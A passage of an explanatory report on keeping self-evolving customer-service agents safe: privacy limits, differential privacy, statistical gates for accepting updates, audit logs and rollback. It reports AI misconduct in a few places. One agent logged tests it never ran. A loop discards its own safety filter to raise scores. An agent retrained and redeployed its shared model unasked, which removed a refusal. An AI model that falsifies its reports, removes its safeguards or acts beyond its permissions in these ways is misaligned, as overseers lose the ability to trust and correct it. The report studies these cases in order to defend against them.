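Tool permissions limit what the agent can do with the details it still has. The shop could restrict the email tool to the address on the current order, and make the sharing tool create links that only named recipients can open. These limits have to be in code that the agent can't rewrite. An instruction to be discreet is weaker because it competes with the task. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that models leaked more private memories when they put finishing the task first and when conversations were longer. A loop that rewards only completed tasks might therefore favour changes that make the agent less discreet, though the paper did not test self-evolving agents.

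Default permissions can be very broad. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library for building and retraining agents. Two of its built-in tools run whatever code the model writes, with the same passwords, files and network access as the training program. Narrower permissions will sometimes block a legitimate request, such as a customer's request to send a receipt to her accountant.

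### Planting marked records

The shop can test these controls by planting invented customers with distinctive details and searching for those details later. Both Jarin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used this method. It works best if each detail belongs to only one invented person, so that a match reveals the source. The details should also look real, because Wang and colleagues warn that a capable agent can infer from an obvious placeholder that it is being tested.

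The shop should search the agent's memories, skills, tools and logs, as well as its replies to other test customers. The test should include ordinary tasks as well as direct questions, because in Jarin and colleagues' tests, Copilot never gave a person's age when asked for it but disclosed it while doing a related task.

As when testing a judge, a clean result only puts a likely upper limit on the true rate. If 300 independent checks find nothing, the rate is probably below 1%. The method is inexpensive and doesn't affect real customers, as long as the shop keeps the invented conversations from becoming lessons. But an exact search misses paraphrases, and no text search can find a detail that a reader could only infer.

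### Training with differential privacy

If the shop trains on conversations, it can first choose which parts the model learns to reproduce. In AgentTune's format for training data, text that a tool returns stays visible to the model, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it. In one test, this raised a small model's score on contract questions from 41.0% to 45.8%, but Lyngkhoi and colleagues did not measure its effect on privacy. The format also gives double weight to the agent's own tool calls, so an address that the agent types into a delivery request would count twice as much as ordinary text.

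Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by only a limited factor, set by ε (epsilon), apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The usual method limits how much each record can influence an update to the weights, then adds random noise.

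Suppose δ is zero and a model trained without Mrs Okafor's record would have a one-in-a-million chance of printing her address. With her record and ε = 1, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million. With ε = 10, the limit is about 2.2%, which is little protection. If ten rounds of training each use her record with ε = 1, simple addition gives a total of ε = 10. More precise methods give a lower total, but it still grows with every round.

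The guarantee covers only training, so the agent can still read Mrs Okafor's address from memory and repeat it. The guarantee also applies to one record, or to one person if the operator groups all of that person's records together. A self-evolving agent can break this grouping by repeating her address to another customer. The address then becomes part of that customer's record too, and the guarantee for her own records no longer limits its influence on the trained model.

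Differentially private training makes a model less useful because the model can learn very little from any one record, so it can't learn a good rule that only one conversation illustrates. This kind of training therefore makes most sense for a company with many customers who have similar problems. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) mentions earlier work that applied differential privacy to examples in a model's context. None of the studies above tests differentially private training in a self-evolving loop, so we don't know how much it would reduce performance there.

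### Logs that hold personal data

Finding out why an agent changed requires a detailed record of its inputs and actions, and that record may be the largest collection of personal data in the system. Lyngkhoi and colleagues say that AgentTune writes its audit records without redaction. In their example of a bank's identity check, the customer's name, date of birth, employer and income go into the log and from there into the retraining data. Because AgentTune has no built-in point for redacting these records, they advise operators to add a redaction step in front of it.

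Redaction can remove evidence that an auditor needs. For example, an auditor who suspects that the agent refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign names can't check this if the names have been redacted from the log.

The shop could keep two logs. One would hold scores, decisions and record numbers for a long time. The other would hold the full conversations for perhaps 60 days, and only a few people could access it. Before the full text expires, the shop could run its bias checks and keep the totals. But if someone discovers a new kind of fault a year later, the shop will no longer have the conversations that could explain it.

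### Deleting a record that later skills depend on

If Mrs Okafor asks the shop to delete her data, the shop can easily remove the conversation. But the agent may have used it to write a lesson, then used the lesson to write two skills. As with Shang and colleagues' flawed git skill, deleting the source doesn't delete what the agent derived from it.

To find them, the shop needs the lineage of each skill, so more logging makes a deletion request easier to honour. The lineage can consist of record numbers, without names or conversation text. The shop can then check each descendant. A skill that mentions her operation has to be deleted or rewritten, while a general rule about late parcels may contain nothing about her. Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators require "functional deletion", which means that deleted information can no longer be retrieved or used in later outputs or tool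 calls. A skill that still relies on her details would fail that standard even if it didn't include her name.

Private data is hardest to remove from a model's weights. In draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, the UK's data regulator said that erasing data from a model may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. An operator can prepare by starting each training round from the original model and using only the records it still holds. The next round then produces a model without the deleted record's data, unless another record repeats its details. If each round instead continues from the previous weights, the operator has to go back to a version that predates training on the record and repeat all later training without it.

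## Deciding whether to accept an update

A new memory, a rewritten skill or a retrained set of weights produces a candidate version of the agent, and the gate decides whether that candidate replaces the current version. Hamm and Zhang point out in *TAME* (2026) that most loops keep a change if it raises the average score on a set of validation cases, test cases that the operator reserves for this decision. This greedy gate is simple, but it often accepts useless changes and can accept harmful ones.

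### Two faults in the greedy gate

The first fault is that validation scores are noisy. If the shop has 50 validation cases and its agent passes 60% of them, the standard error of that pass rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. If two equally good versions each ran on a separate draw of 50 cases, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 10 points. A change that does nothing would therefore raise the score 46% of the time, and the greedy gate would accept it whenever that happened.

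The second fault is that an average can hide a large loss. Suppose the shop gives equal weight to five types of request, and an update raises the scores on four of them by 6 points each but lowers the fifth by 20. The average still rises by (4 × 6 − 20) ÷ 5 = 0.8 points, so the greedy gate accepts the update, even if the fifth type is requests for another customer's address.

Losses like this are common. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran a greedy loop on five benchmarks with four models. The changes the loop accepted broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases the agent had already solved, depending on the benchmark and model.

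### How many cases a comparison needs

If each version runs on its own cases, the number of cases each one needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates and d is their difference. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. To detect an improvement from 60% to 65%, the shop would need about 1,500 cases per version.

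Running both versions on the same cases reduces this number, because a case that both versions pass or both fail says nothing about which is better. If the versions disagree on a share q of the cases, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (q − d²) ÷ d²

| Gain to detect | Separate cases, per version | Same cases, 10% disagreement | Same cases, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,500 | 310 | 620 |
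| 10 points | 350 | 70 | 150 |
| 20 points | 80 | not possible | 30 |

The amount of disagreement varies between loops. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the quantity in brackets ranged from 0.03 to 0.2, which covers the last two columns.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise, but the greedy rule would still accept too many useless updates. With 50 shared cases and a 10% disagreement rate, a useless change would raise the score about 40% of the time. The gate must therefore also require a gain larger than chance would often produce.

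A held-out set is too small to measure an improvement if a single case moves the score by more than the smallest change that matters. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. Wahi does not hold out any cases from suites with fewer than 20.

Wahi's largest suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. One optimisation run raised the training score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5, or two cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but if the two versions disagreed on 10% of cases, a change with no real effect would still gain two or more cases about one time in eight. A held-out set this small can't confirm a modest gain, though it can reveal a collapse.

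### Reusing the same validation cases

A loop that uses the same cases every round to decide whether to accept an update gradually selects versions that suit those cases. Hu and Tang saw this in GEPA, a program that improves prompts by reflecting on failures. They started it from the best prompt it had already found, so there was little left to gain. With 16 validation cases, the reported improvement was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 cases, the reported improvements were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real improvements were 0.8 and 1.9 points.

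Hiding the validation cases from the proposer helps only partly. Hamm and Zhang ran greedy loops on six types of puzzle. With ten validation cases per type, the loop overstated its gain by 6.8 points when the proposer could see the cases and by 4.6 points when it could not. With 40 cases per type, the overstatement was about one point whether or not the proposer could see them.

An operator could draw fresh cases for every decision, but this uses up a great many. Hamm and Zhang prove that a loop can safely reuse one set if the proposer learns nothing from it except whether the gate accepted each change. Every score on the set is then within this distance of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ:

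ε = √{[k × ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT ÷ δ)] ÷ 2n}

T is the number of rounds, k the largest number of accepted updates before the operator replaces the set, K the number of categories, m the number of versions tested per round and n the number of cases per category. The proof works because a sequence of accept-or-reject decisions carries little information, and rejections add almost none.

With 100 rounds, ten acceptances, five categories, two versions per round and δ = 5%, the shop would need about 11,300 reused cases per category to keep every error within 5 points. With fresh cases, it would need about 2,100 per category in each round, or 212,000 per category over the 100 rounds. Both figures assume the worst case, but few operators could collect that many cases. Hiding the scores is therefore good practice, but it rarely gives a small validation set a formal guarantee.

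Safe reuse also requires a limit on how much the agent can memorise. An agent with unlimited memory could store the answer to every case it has learned from, like the compiler that looked up its outputs in a table. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) measure this as capacity, the largest number of cases for which the versions an agent can reach could, between them, produce every possible pattern of answers. They prove that a self-modifying learner is guaranteed to generalise from limited data, whatever the source of the data, only if this capacity has a limit.

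The Two-Gate rule accepts an update only if it meets two conditions. The error on the validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the possible measurement error and τ is the minimum improvement the operator wants. The new version must also belong to a family of limited capacity that the operator chose before looking at the validation data. With high probability, every accepted update then lowers the true error by at least τ, however often the loop reuses the validation set.

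The proof assumes that cases are independent and come from a source that never changes. It also assumes that the agent cannot weaken the gate, because an agent that can edit its own gate needs another gate to check those edits. The capacity limit is hard to apply to an LLM agent because nobody knows how to calculate the agent's capacity. Limiting the size of its memory and skill library is a sensible substitute, but the guarantee no longer applies.

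### SAGE: counting wins and losses

Wang and colleagues designed the SAGE gate to notice which cases changed. It counts the wins w, which only the new version solves, and the losses ℓ, which only the old version solves. It accepts a change if all three of these conditions hold:

1. **The wins outweigh the losses:** w − λℓ > 0. The weight λ is at least 1, so the operator can make breaking a solved case count for more than solving a new one.
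2. **The change breaks few solved cases:** ℓ divided by the number of cases the old version solved is no more than a limit τ.
3. **Luck is an unlikely explanation:** Pr[Bin(w + ℓ, λ ÷ (1 + λ)) ≥ w] < α. This is the chance of seeing at least w wins among the disagreements if wins and losses only balanced out in the long run.

With λ = 1, the third condition treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. Eight wins and no losses would occur by chance 0.4% of the time, so the change passes at α = 5%. A result at least as good as five wins and three losses would occur 36% of the time, so SAGE rejects a change with that record, though a greedy gate would accept it. The smallest record that can pass is five wins and no losses, or eight wins and no losses with λ = 2.

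The test limits the chance of wrongly accepting an update to α when comparing one pair of versions on cases that weren't used to choose them, but it does not limit errors over a whole run. If a loop tested 50 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 92% chance that at least one passed. Reusing the cases weakens the guarantee further, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. SAGE also requires a reliable verifier that marks each case as pass or fail.

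In the paper's experiments, the greedy loop and the SAGE loop had the same proposer and budget. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, updates broke a smaller share of solved cases under SAGE than under the greedy loop, and in 13 SAGE's updates broke none. The gate partly enforces this, so the final scores are more informative. SAGE's were higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing wins and losses accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the statistical test added the other 2.5. The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between runs.

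### TAME: comparing each category with the original

SAGE limits what one update can break, but small losses can still add up over many updates. TAME, Hamm and Zhang's framework, sets a separate floor for each category. A gate accepts a candidate only if

average gain over the current version ≥ τ, and

score in every category ≥ anchor − η

The margin τ guards against lucky gains, and the tolerance η allows small losses. The anchor can be the current version's score, the original version's score, or the best score the loop has reached in that category.

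The choice of anchor affects how far an agent can drift over many updates. Say the shop's agent refuses 95% of harmful requests and the gate tolerates a 3-point drop. If the gate compares each candidate with the current version, ten accepted updates could lower the refusal rate to 65%. Comparing each candidate with the original version would reject any that measured below 92%. An alarm that checks bias only from one round to the next can miss gradual drift in the same way.

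If the true scores are within ε of the measured ones, comparing with the original guarantees that

true score in any round ≥ true original score − η − 2ε

With a 3-point tolerance and a 2-point measurement error, no category can fall more than 7 points below its original level, however many updates the loop accepts. Using the best score so far as the anchor protects later gains in the same way. If τ is larger than the possible error in the measured average gain, every accepted update also raises the true average.

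These guarantees assume that the cases are independent and hidden from the proposer, and that the grader never changes. A grader that is wrong by at most β weakens the guarantee by 2β. If the grader is a language model with unmeasured bias, there is no guarantee.

In simulations that met every condition, none of the 608,743 accepted updates lowered the true average. But this required very large test sets. With 100 cases per category, the gate needed a 19-point margin and accepted only one update in 18,000 runs.

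With smaller margins, the formal guarantee no longer applied, but comparing updates with the original version still worked. When improving one category often harmed another, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20 to 58% of runs that compared updates with the current version, but in fewer than 1% of runs that compared them with the original or the best score so far.

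Hamm and Zhang also let Qwen3-4B rewrite its own prompt for the six types of puzzle. They tested each gate in 15 runs of 50 decisions.

| Gate | Gain in average score | Runs in which a category fell more than 20 points below its start |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44 points | 7 of 15 |
| Average gain with a margin | 40 points | 6 of 15 |
| Margin, and comparison with the current version | 34 points | 0 of 15 |
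| Margin, and comparison with the original | 37 points | 0 of 15 |
| Margin, and comparison with the best so far | 34 points | 0 of 15 |

In one greedy or average-only run, a single update raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered the score on geometry puzzles from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs with such a loss had recovered by the end, so testing only the final version would have missed every loss, even though users would have encountered the worse versions in between. The runs were too short to show a difference between the three anchors, so only the proof and the simulations support the case against comparing with the current version.

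### Tests that stay valid while the loop watches

An ordinary significance test assumes that the operator fixes the number of cases in advance. A loop that checks the result after every case and stops when it looks good is much more likely to accept an update that only did well by chance. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of this error no matter how often the loop checks.

One kind of anytime-valid test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on the new version each time the two versions disagree. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the gate accepts when the stake reaches 20.

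PACE, a gate that Hu and Tang describe, bets half its stake on every disagreement, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Starting from a stake of 1, seven straight wins raise it to about 17, and an eighth raises it to about 26, which is enough to accept the update. SAGE's fixed test can accept after five straight wins. PACE requires more because it can stop at any time.

A loop also needs to control errors across many updates. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, divides a total error budget δ₀ among successive tests, so that the k-th test receives

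δₖ = δ₀ ÷ [Z × k × log²(k + 1)]

The constant Z makes the shares add up to δ₀ even if the loop never stops. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%, so later changes need much stronger evidence.

Sengupta's gate runs both versions on the same tasks and accepts a change to the harness if

L − ε × W ≥ −tolerance

L is the lower end of a confidence range for the gain, calculated at level δₖ. W measures how differently the two versions' rewards are distributed, and ε represents how strongly an update changes the agent's future work. Correcting for this change matters because the validation cases come from past work. For example, if the shop's agent becomes more generous, it may attract more customers who want refunds. Each decision also produces a certificate that records the verdict and how much of the error budget the decision used.

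If the agent does not influence its environment, this method keeps the chance of ever accepting a harmful change at or below δ₀. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee holds when the agent changes its own environment, partly because the correction requires a known limit on ε. The gate may also reject changes indefinitely. Sengupta left the gate out of the live software-repair tests to save time, so their results (four more tasks solved out of 52 with one strong model and five more with another) do not show whether it works.

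### Limiting the share of harmful updates

A gate that tries to avoid even one harmful update can stop a loop from improving. In experiments by Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, one gate of this kind accepted nothing in 30 runs of 30 rounds each, and another accepted three updates in total. Their own gate, TRUST, instead limits the false evolution rate:

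false evolution rate = expected value of (harmful updates accepted ÷ all updates accepted)

An update counts as harmful if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance.

TRUST also uses a betting test, but its threshold falls as the loop accepts more updates. In the experiments, the false evolution rate was limited to 30%, divided over 30 rounds. If the division is even, α is 0.01 × (1 + the number of updates accepted so far), so the stake must reach 100 for the first update to be accepted and 33 for the third. A language model can give promising changes a larger share of the 30%. It must do so before it sees their validation results, so the limit holds even if it guesses badly.

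TRUST raises the threshold for accepting an update by a correction, β, for cases that the loop has used before. The guarantee holds only if β is large enough to cover the bias from reuse, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating it from data.

Even if β is large enough, the guarantee is loose. With the chosen tolerance of 10 points, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lower the score by 10 points or more, and any number to lower it by 9. The measured results were much better, averaged over three benchmarks and two models with five runs of each combination.

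| Gate | Final gain | Accepted updates that brought no gain | Largest drop from an earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 5.0 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 0.01 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 0.05 points |

The final gains are too close to show that TRUST finds a better agent, and the greedy gate gained more in two of the six combinations. But TRUST reached a similar result with far fewer bad intermediate versions. It accepted only 11 to 21% of the changes that would have helped, compared with 38 to 60% for the greedy gate, so a few good updates provided most of the gain.

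### A fixed check that outranks the judge

Some changes should never reach a statistical test, such as one that tells the agent to read the answer files. Wahi's acceptance rule, under which the judge cannot overrule a fixed check, can be written for a prompt S and a proposed change p as:

apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

keep p only if R(S + p) ≥ R(S)

M is the result of the fixed checks, T is the judge's verdict and R is the pass rate on the training cases.

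Wahi's 13 logged rejections and reversals had these causes:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The six changes in the first row are the ones the judge had approved. The two changes with too many examples point to a maintenance problem, since the proposer's instructions allowed up to three examples per change but the fixed check allowed only one. An operator can avoid this mismatch by taking both limits from the same settings file.

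The rule's final comparison is a greedy gate that also accepts ties, and it uses cases the proposer has studied, so it will keep many useless changes. It may also discard good ones, because a drop of one case triggers a reversal and Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by that much. An operator could keep the fixed checks and replace the final comparison with a paired test and a floor for each category.

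### A regression suite that covers safety

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that every candidate must pass, however much it improves elsewhere. The shop's suite might look like the one below, though the right limits depend on how much harm a failure would do.

| Part of the suite | Cases | Limit for accepting an update |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | At least 150 for each type of complaint | No type more than 5 points below the original version |
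| Harmful requests | 300 | Refusal rate no more than 2 points below the original |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | 300 | Refusal rate no more than 2 points above the original |
| Privacy | 300 checks with invented customers | No private detail reaches another customer |
| Bias | Matched prompts for each group | Gap between groups no more than 5 points above the original |
| Past failures | Every confirmed incident, plus reworded versions | All pass |

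Each part needs its own limit because a gain in one does not make up for a loss in another. The third row prevents an agent from passing the second by refusing everything. Comparing with the original version catches slow declines, such as the loss of refusals that Shao and colleagues measured during self-training. If the original version was unsafe, matching it is not enough, so the shop also needs an absolute minimum.

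The number of cases determines how far the shop can trust each limit. If two equally safe versions disagree on 4% of the 300 harmful requests, the suite would wrongly reject the candidate about 3% of the time. A candidate that refuses 5 percentage points fewer of these requests, and disagrees with the original on 7% of them, would pass about 3% of the time. With six independent parts that each wrongly reject 3% of good candidates, the whole suite would reject about 17% of them. The shop can use new cases to retest candidates that narrowly fail, but this also gives bad updates a second chance to pass.

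The proposer should not see the test suite, although it may already have seen past failures in the conversations it learned from. Reworded versions of those failures check whether the update fixes the problem or only handles the original wording. The tests should run with the candidate's new memories and skills loaded.

Hamm and Zhang warn that an update can remove one of several safeguards against the same failure without changing any test score. For example, the shop might have both an instruction about refund limits and a program that blocks excessive refunds. If an update deletes the instruction, every refund test still passes because the program catches the mistakes. But if the program later failed, nothing would stop excessive refunds. The shop can check for this problem by testing each safeguard in a sandbox with the others switched off.

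Hamm and Zhang recommend comparing the updated agent with the original version on safety categories, but their experiments covered only puzzles and simulated skills. The evidence for using this method on refusals, privacy and bias is therefore indirect.

### Whether statistical gates produce better agents

Hu and Tang's results are the best argument against more complicated gates. In the study whose design they fixed in advance, none of the three alternatives they tested reliably beat the greedy gate over whole runs. With 16 validation cases, a gate that used results from an earlier trial finished 2.1 points below greedy on average. A gate that chose a candidate on half the cases and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear. A standard paired test did much worse on sorting questions, losing 7.4 points of the gain with one model and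 12.3 with another.

That paired test is the same as SAGE's third condition with λ = 1, yet Wang and colleagues found large benefits from SAGE. The size of the test set may partly explain the difference. With 16 cases, five wins and no losses is a measured gain of 31 points, so the test rejects almost every real improvement. An operator with so few cases should collect more before adding a stricter test. Hu and Tang did not test SAGE, TAME or TRUST, and their tasks did not involve tool-using agents.

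They also looked mainly at the final average, where the greedy gate is strongest. In Hamm and Zhang's experiment with Qwen3-4B, the greedy gate also had the highest average gain, but nearly half its runs included an intermediate version with a large loss in one category. A greedy gate may therefore be enough for an offline loop if the operator tests the final version on fresh cases before release. A loop that releases every accepted version needs category floors and a margin, even if they slow it down.

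Whatever rule is used to accept updates, the operator needs an estimate of the real gain. Hu and Tang suggest running the original and current versions on 64 cases that the loop never uses for selection, which takes 128 test runs. In their experiments, this removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

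### What no gate can guarantee

Better statistics cannot produce a gate that works for every possible update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no fully automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a candidate that defeats any given gate:

1. Start with an agent that fails a task, so its score is 0.
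2. Build a candidate that runs the gate on itself. If the gate would accept the candidate, the candidate fails the task. If the gate would reject it, the candidate succeeds.
3. If the gate accepts, it has accepted a candidate that is no improvement. If it rejects, it has missed a real improvement.

A standard theorem of computing shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Randomizing the gate doesn't help if it must be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but that candidate still exists.

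This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often a real gate goes wrong. A gate can completely avoid one of the two errors, accepting a bad update, by rejecting everything or by accepting only updates that come with a valid mathematical proof of improvement, but it then misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, although people also make mistakes.

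Bounded testing restores both guarantees for a narrower question. If the gate tests a fixed number of candidates for at most a fixed number of steps each, it can always find one that improves the score within that limit, if one exists. The trick in the proof no longer works because the candidate would have to run the entire gate inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows.

The true score can still fall, even without cheating or random error. Moser and colleagues construct an agent that can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to finish any before the time limit. Its measured score starts at 0 and its true score at 10. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, even though every update the gate accepted did raise the measured score.

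One suggestion is to use short tests in each round and longer ones from time to time. For example, if a shop usually tests its customer service agent on conversations that end after five messages, the test can't show whether a promised refund arrives the following week. Once a month, the shop could follow a sample of conversations long enough to see whether the refund arrives, and compare the current agent with the original on how often it does.

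## Auditing the loop, rolling it back and assigning responsibility

Any gate will sometimes accept a harmful update. Someone then has to find out which change caused the harm, return the agent to a state that worked, and decide whether the loop may run again. The team can do this only if it starts keeping records of changes and copies of the agent before the first round.

### What an auditor must be able to reconstruct

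Suppose customers complain in December that the agent refunds delivery charges for some late parcels but not for others. An auditor has to trace the agent's replies to the change that caused them, then find that change's source data, proposer, scores, gate decision, lineage and approver. An invented record for one change might look like this.

| Question | Entry for change 214 |
|---|---|
| What changed? | Old lesson: offer to refund the delivery charge straight away. New lesson: check the tracking record, and refund the charge if the courier caused the delay |
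| Source data | Conversations 8841, 8907 and 9012 |
| Lineage | Agent version 31; builds on changes 162 and 188 |
| Proposer | Model name and version; instructions version 9 |
| Prediction | Solves more late-parcel cases; may fail where tracking data is missing |
| Graders | Judge version 7, which passed 8 of 100 planted failures; payment check version 3 |
| Scores on 150 late-parcel cases | Old version solved 108, new version 121 (17 gained, 4 lost) |
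| Safety tests | Refused 287 of 300 harmful requests (original version: 288); leaked nothing in 300 privacy checks |
| Gate decision | Accept, under gate version 4, 12 November 2026, 09:40 |
| Rejected drafts | Changes 212 and 213, which refunded customers who had typed a wrong address |
| Approver | The customer-service manager, by name, at 11:15, after reading the four lost cases |
| Way back | Saved copy of version 31 |

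With this record, the auditor finds a likely explanation within minutes. The proposer had warned about missing tracking data, and the manager had seen four cases that the new lesson got wrong.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites the code around a coding agent. The loop's proposer must predict which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. The next round compares these predictions with the results, then confirms or reverts the edit. This helps an auditor distinguish a change that worked for the stated reason from one that worked by chance.

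Rejected drafts belong in the record because a proposer that tries often enough will eventually succeed by chance. If change 214 had no real effect, there would still be about a 0.4% chance that at least 17 of the 21 changed cases were gains. The chance that at least one of three such drafts does this well is about 1%, and it rises to about one in six with 50 drafts.

The record should also identify the version of each grader. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends logging evaluator definitions in the same way as prompts and agent code. If the shop later discovers that judge version 7 was too lenient, it can list every change that relied on that judge. The record holds conversation numbers instead of text so that it does not become another store of personal data.

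Existing software often leaves some of this out. Lyngkhoi and colleagues acknowledge that AgentTune's event log doesn't identify which of several agents produced an event and keeps no rejected branches. The log also stores a person's correction as an ordinary observation, so in training the correction looks the same as a response from the agent's environment. Hermes passes approved skills to other agents without tracking where the skills came from, according to Lin and colleagues. The survey *Always-On Agents* found that 153 of 435 works dealt with the origin of stored information, but mostly through static logs. Few kept a lineage that an operator could search and prune, which deletion and rollback require.

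### Protecting the log

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a log that one controlling component writes and from which nobody can delete entries. The component adds exactly one entry for each decision. If it refuses a change, it records the rule the change would have broken. If it accepts the change, it records the new state and a proof that every rule still holds.

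An operator can make tampering visible by adding a fingerprint to each entry, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprintᵢ = H(entryᵢ, fingerprintᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one that went into entry 41. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the shop should regularly send the latest one to someone outside the team.

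Fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when it was written. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent wrote a log of tests it had never run, and a tamper-proof system would have preserved that log unchanged. The scoring program therefore has to write the scores itself, and the agent should have no permission to write to the log.

### Why the controls must lie outside the loop

An ordinary agent's weights and tools stay the same between releases, so an auditor has something fixed to compare its behaviour with. Lin and colleagues argue that a loop which can rewrite its own checks has no such anchor. They write one round of change to the agent's design as

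Wₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(Wₜ, φₜ, rₜ)

W is the design, φ is the score and r is the raw feedback. A is the procedure that changes the design, and it is itself part of W. A can therefore change any safety check inside W, even though the check is supposed to limit A.

The loop can remove an agent's safety checks even if the agent has no goal of escaping them. Suppose a safety filter slows the agent down and blocks a few answers that would have scored well. A version without the filter scores higher, so the loop keeps it. Audits also cover only the version tested, and the loop may have replaced a version audited in March by April.

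The remedy is to keep the checks where the loop cannot modify them. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent can write new rules for itself, but it cannot change the evaluator, the gate, the test cases or the record of accepted changes. *Agentic Harness Engineering* also makes the model's settings read-only. Otherwise the proposer could raise the score by switching to a stronger model or allowing more reasoning, and the log would record the improvement as a result of its edits.

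For the shop, the protected area should include the judge, the verifiers, the gate, the hidden tests, the log, the saved copies, the agent's permissions and the stop switch. File permissions and separate accounts have to enforce this boundary, since an agent may ignore a written instruction. To test the boundary, an engineer logs in with the agent's account once a month and tries to change each protected item. Every attempt should fail and leave an entry in the log.

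### How far to trust the rating of 25 combinations

Lin and colleagues also rated how well current defences protect self-evolving agents. They divided an agent into five modules (the model, its memory and prompts, its tools, its ability to redesign itself, and its interactions with other agents) and assessed each module at each of the five stages of the cycle. They rated 17 of the 25 combinations as critical, meaning that no effective defence exists. They judged existing defences insufficient for another seven and found partial protection for only one.

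The researchers rated each combination by analysing what it exposes and which threats and defences earlier work had described. These ratings are expert judgements, so 17 out of 25 is not a measured failure rate.

The paper's case study tested two real systems, Hermes and OpenClaw, but some of its figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of combinations that Hermes exposes as four in one place and seven in another. The main results report that Hermes's scanner blocked one of 40 test attacks, but the conclusion reports five of eight.

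The case study also complicates the claim that no effective defence exists. OpenClaw queued all 40 attacks for a person's approval, so none took effect by itself. But a system that needs approval for each change doesn't meet Lin and colleagues' own definition of self-evolving, so their claim fits best when limited to defences that leave the loop fully autonomous. The 40 out of 40 result also overstates what approval achieves, because the researchers counted an attack as blocked once it was queued and did not test how many a busy person would have approved.

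An operator can still use the grid as a checklist, writing down which control, if any, covers each of the 25 combinations.

### An agent that retrained its own model

An agent can become self-modifying even if nobody set it up that way. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the AI-security company Irregular, describes a case in which the same open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download and change) ran both a coding agent and the application that the agent had to maintain.

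The application translated plain requests into an invented query language and at first got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, retrained it and put the new version into service for both the application and future copies of itself.

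Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less often when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the task or the code pointed to it, though they did not always complete the replacement. In further experiments, a retrained model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the source, and retraining also removed a learned refusal. Each change affected every service that used the model.

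The researchers gave the agent everything it needed, including a route to deployment, so the experiments don't measure how often this happens in ordinary companies. Still, they show that an operator should check the permissions of maintenance agents as well as those of loops designed to learn.

Irregular recommends one control on whether the agent may change the model at all and another on how people test and approve the result. Training and deployment may each be a normal part of an engineer's job, but permission to do each separately doesn't give an agent permission to do both in a row.

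### Which changes need a person

Whether software requires approval for a change often depends on the type of component being changed. In NanoClaw, a program for running agents in containers, an agent's requests to extend its own capabilities need approval, but edits to its memory and instructions leave no approval trail. Changes to memory can matter just as much as new capabilities. In Shao and colleagues' study, stored strategies alone cut a coding agent's refusals by almost half.

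The shop could instead base approval on how much harm a change might do.

| Change | What has to happen before release |
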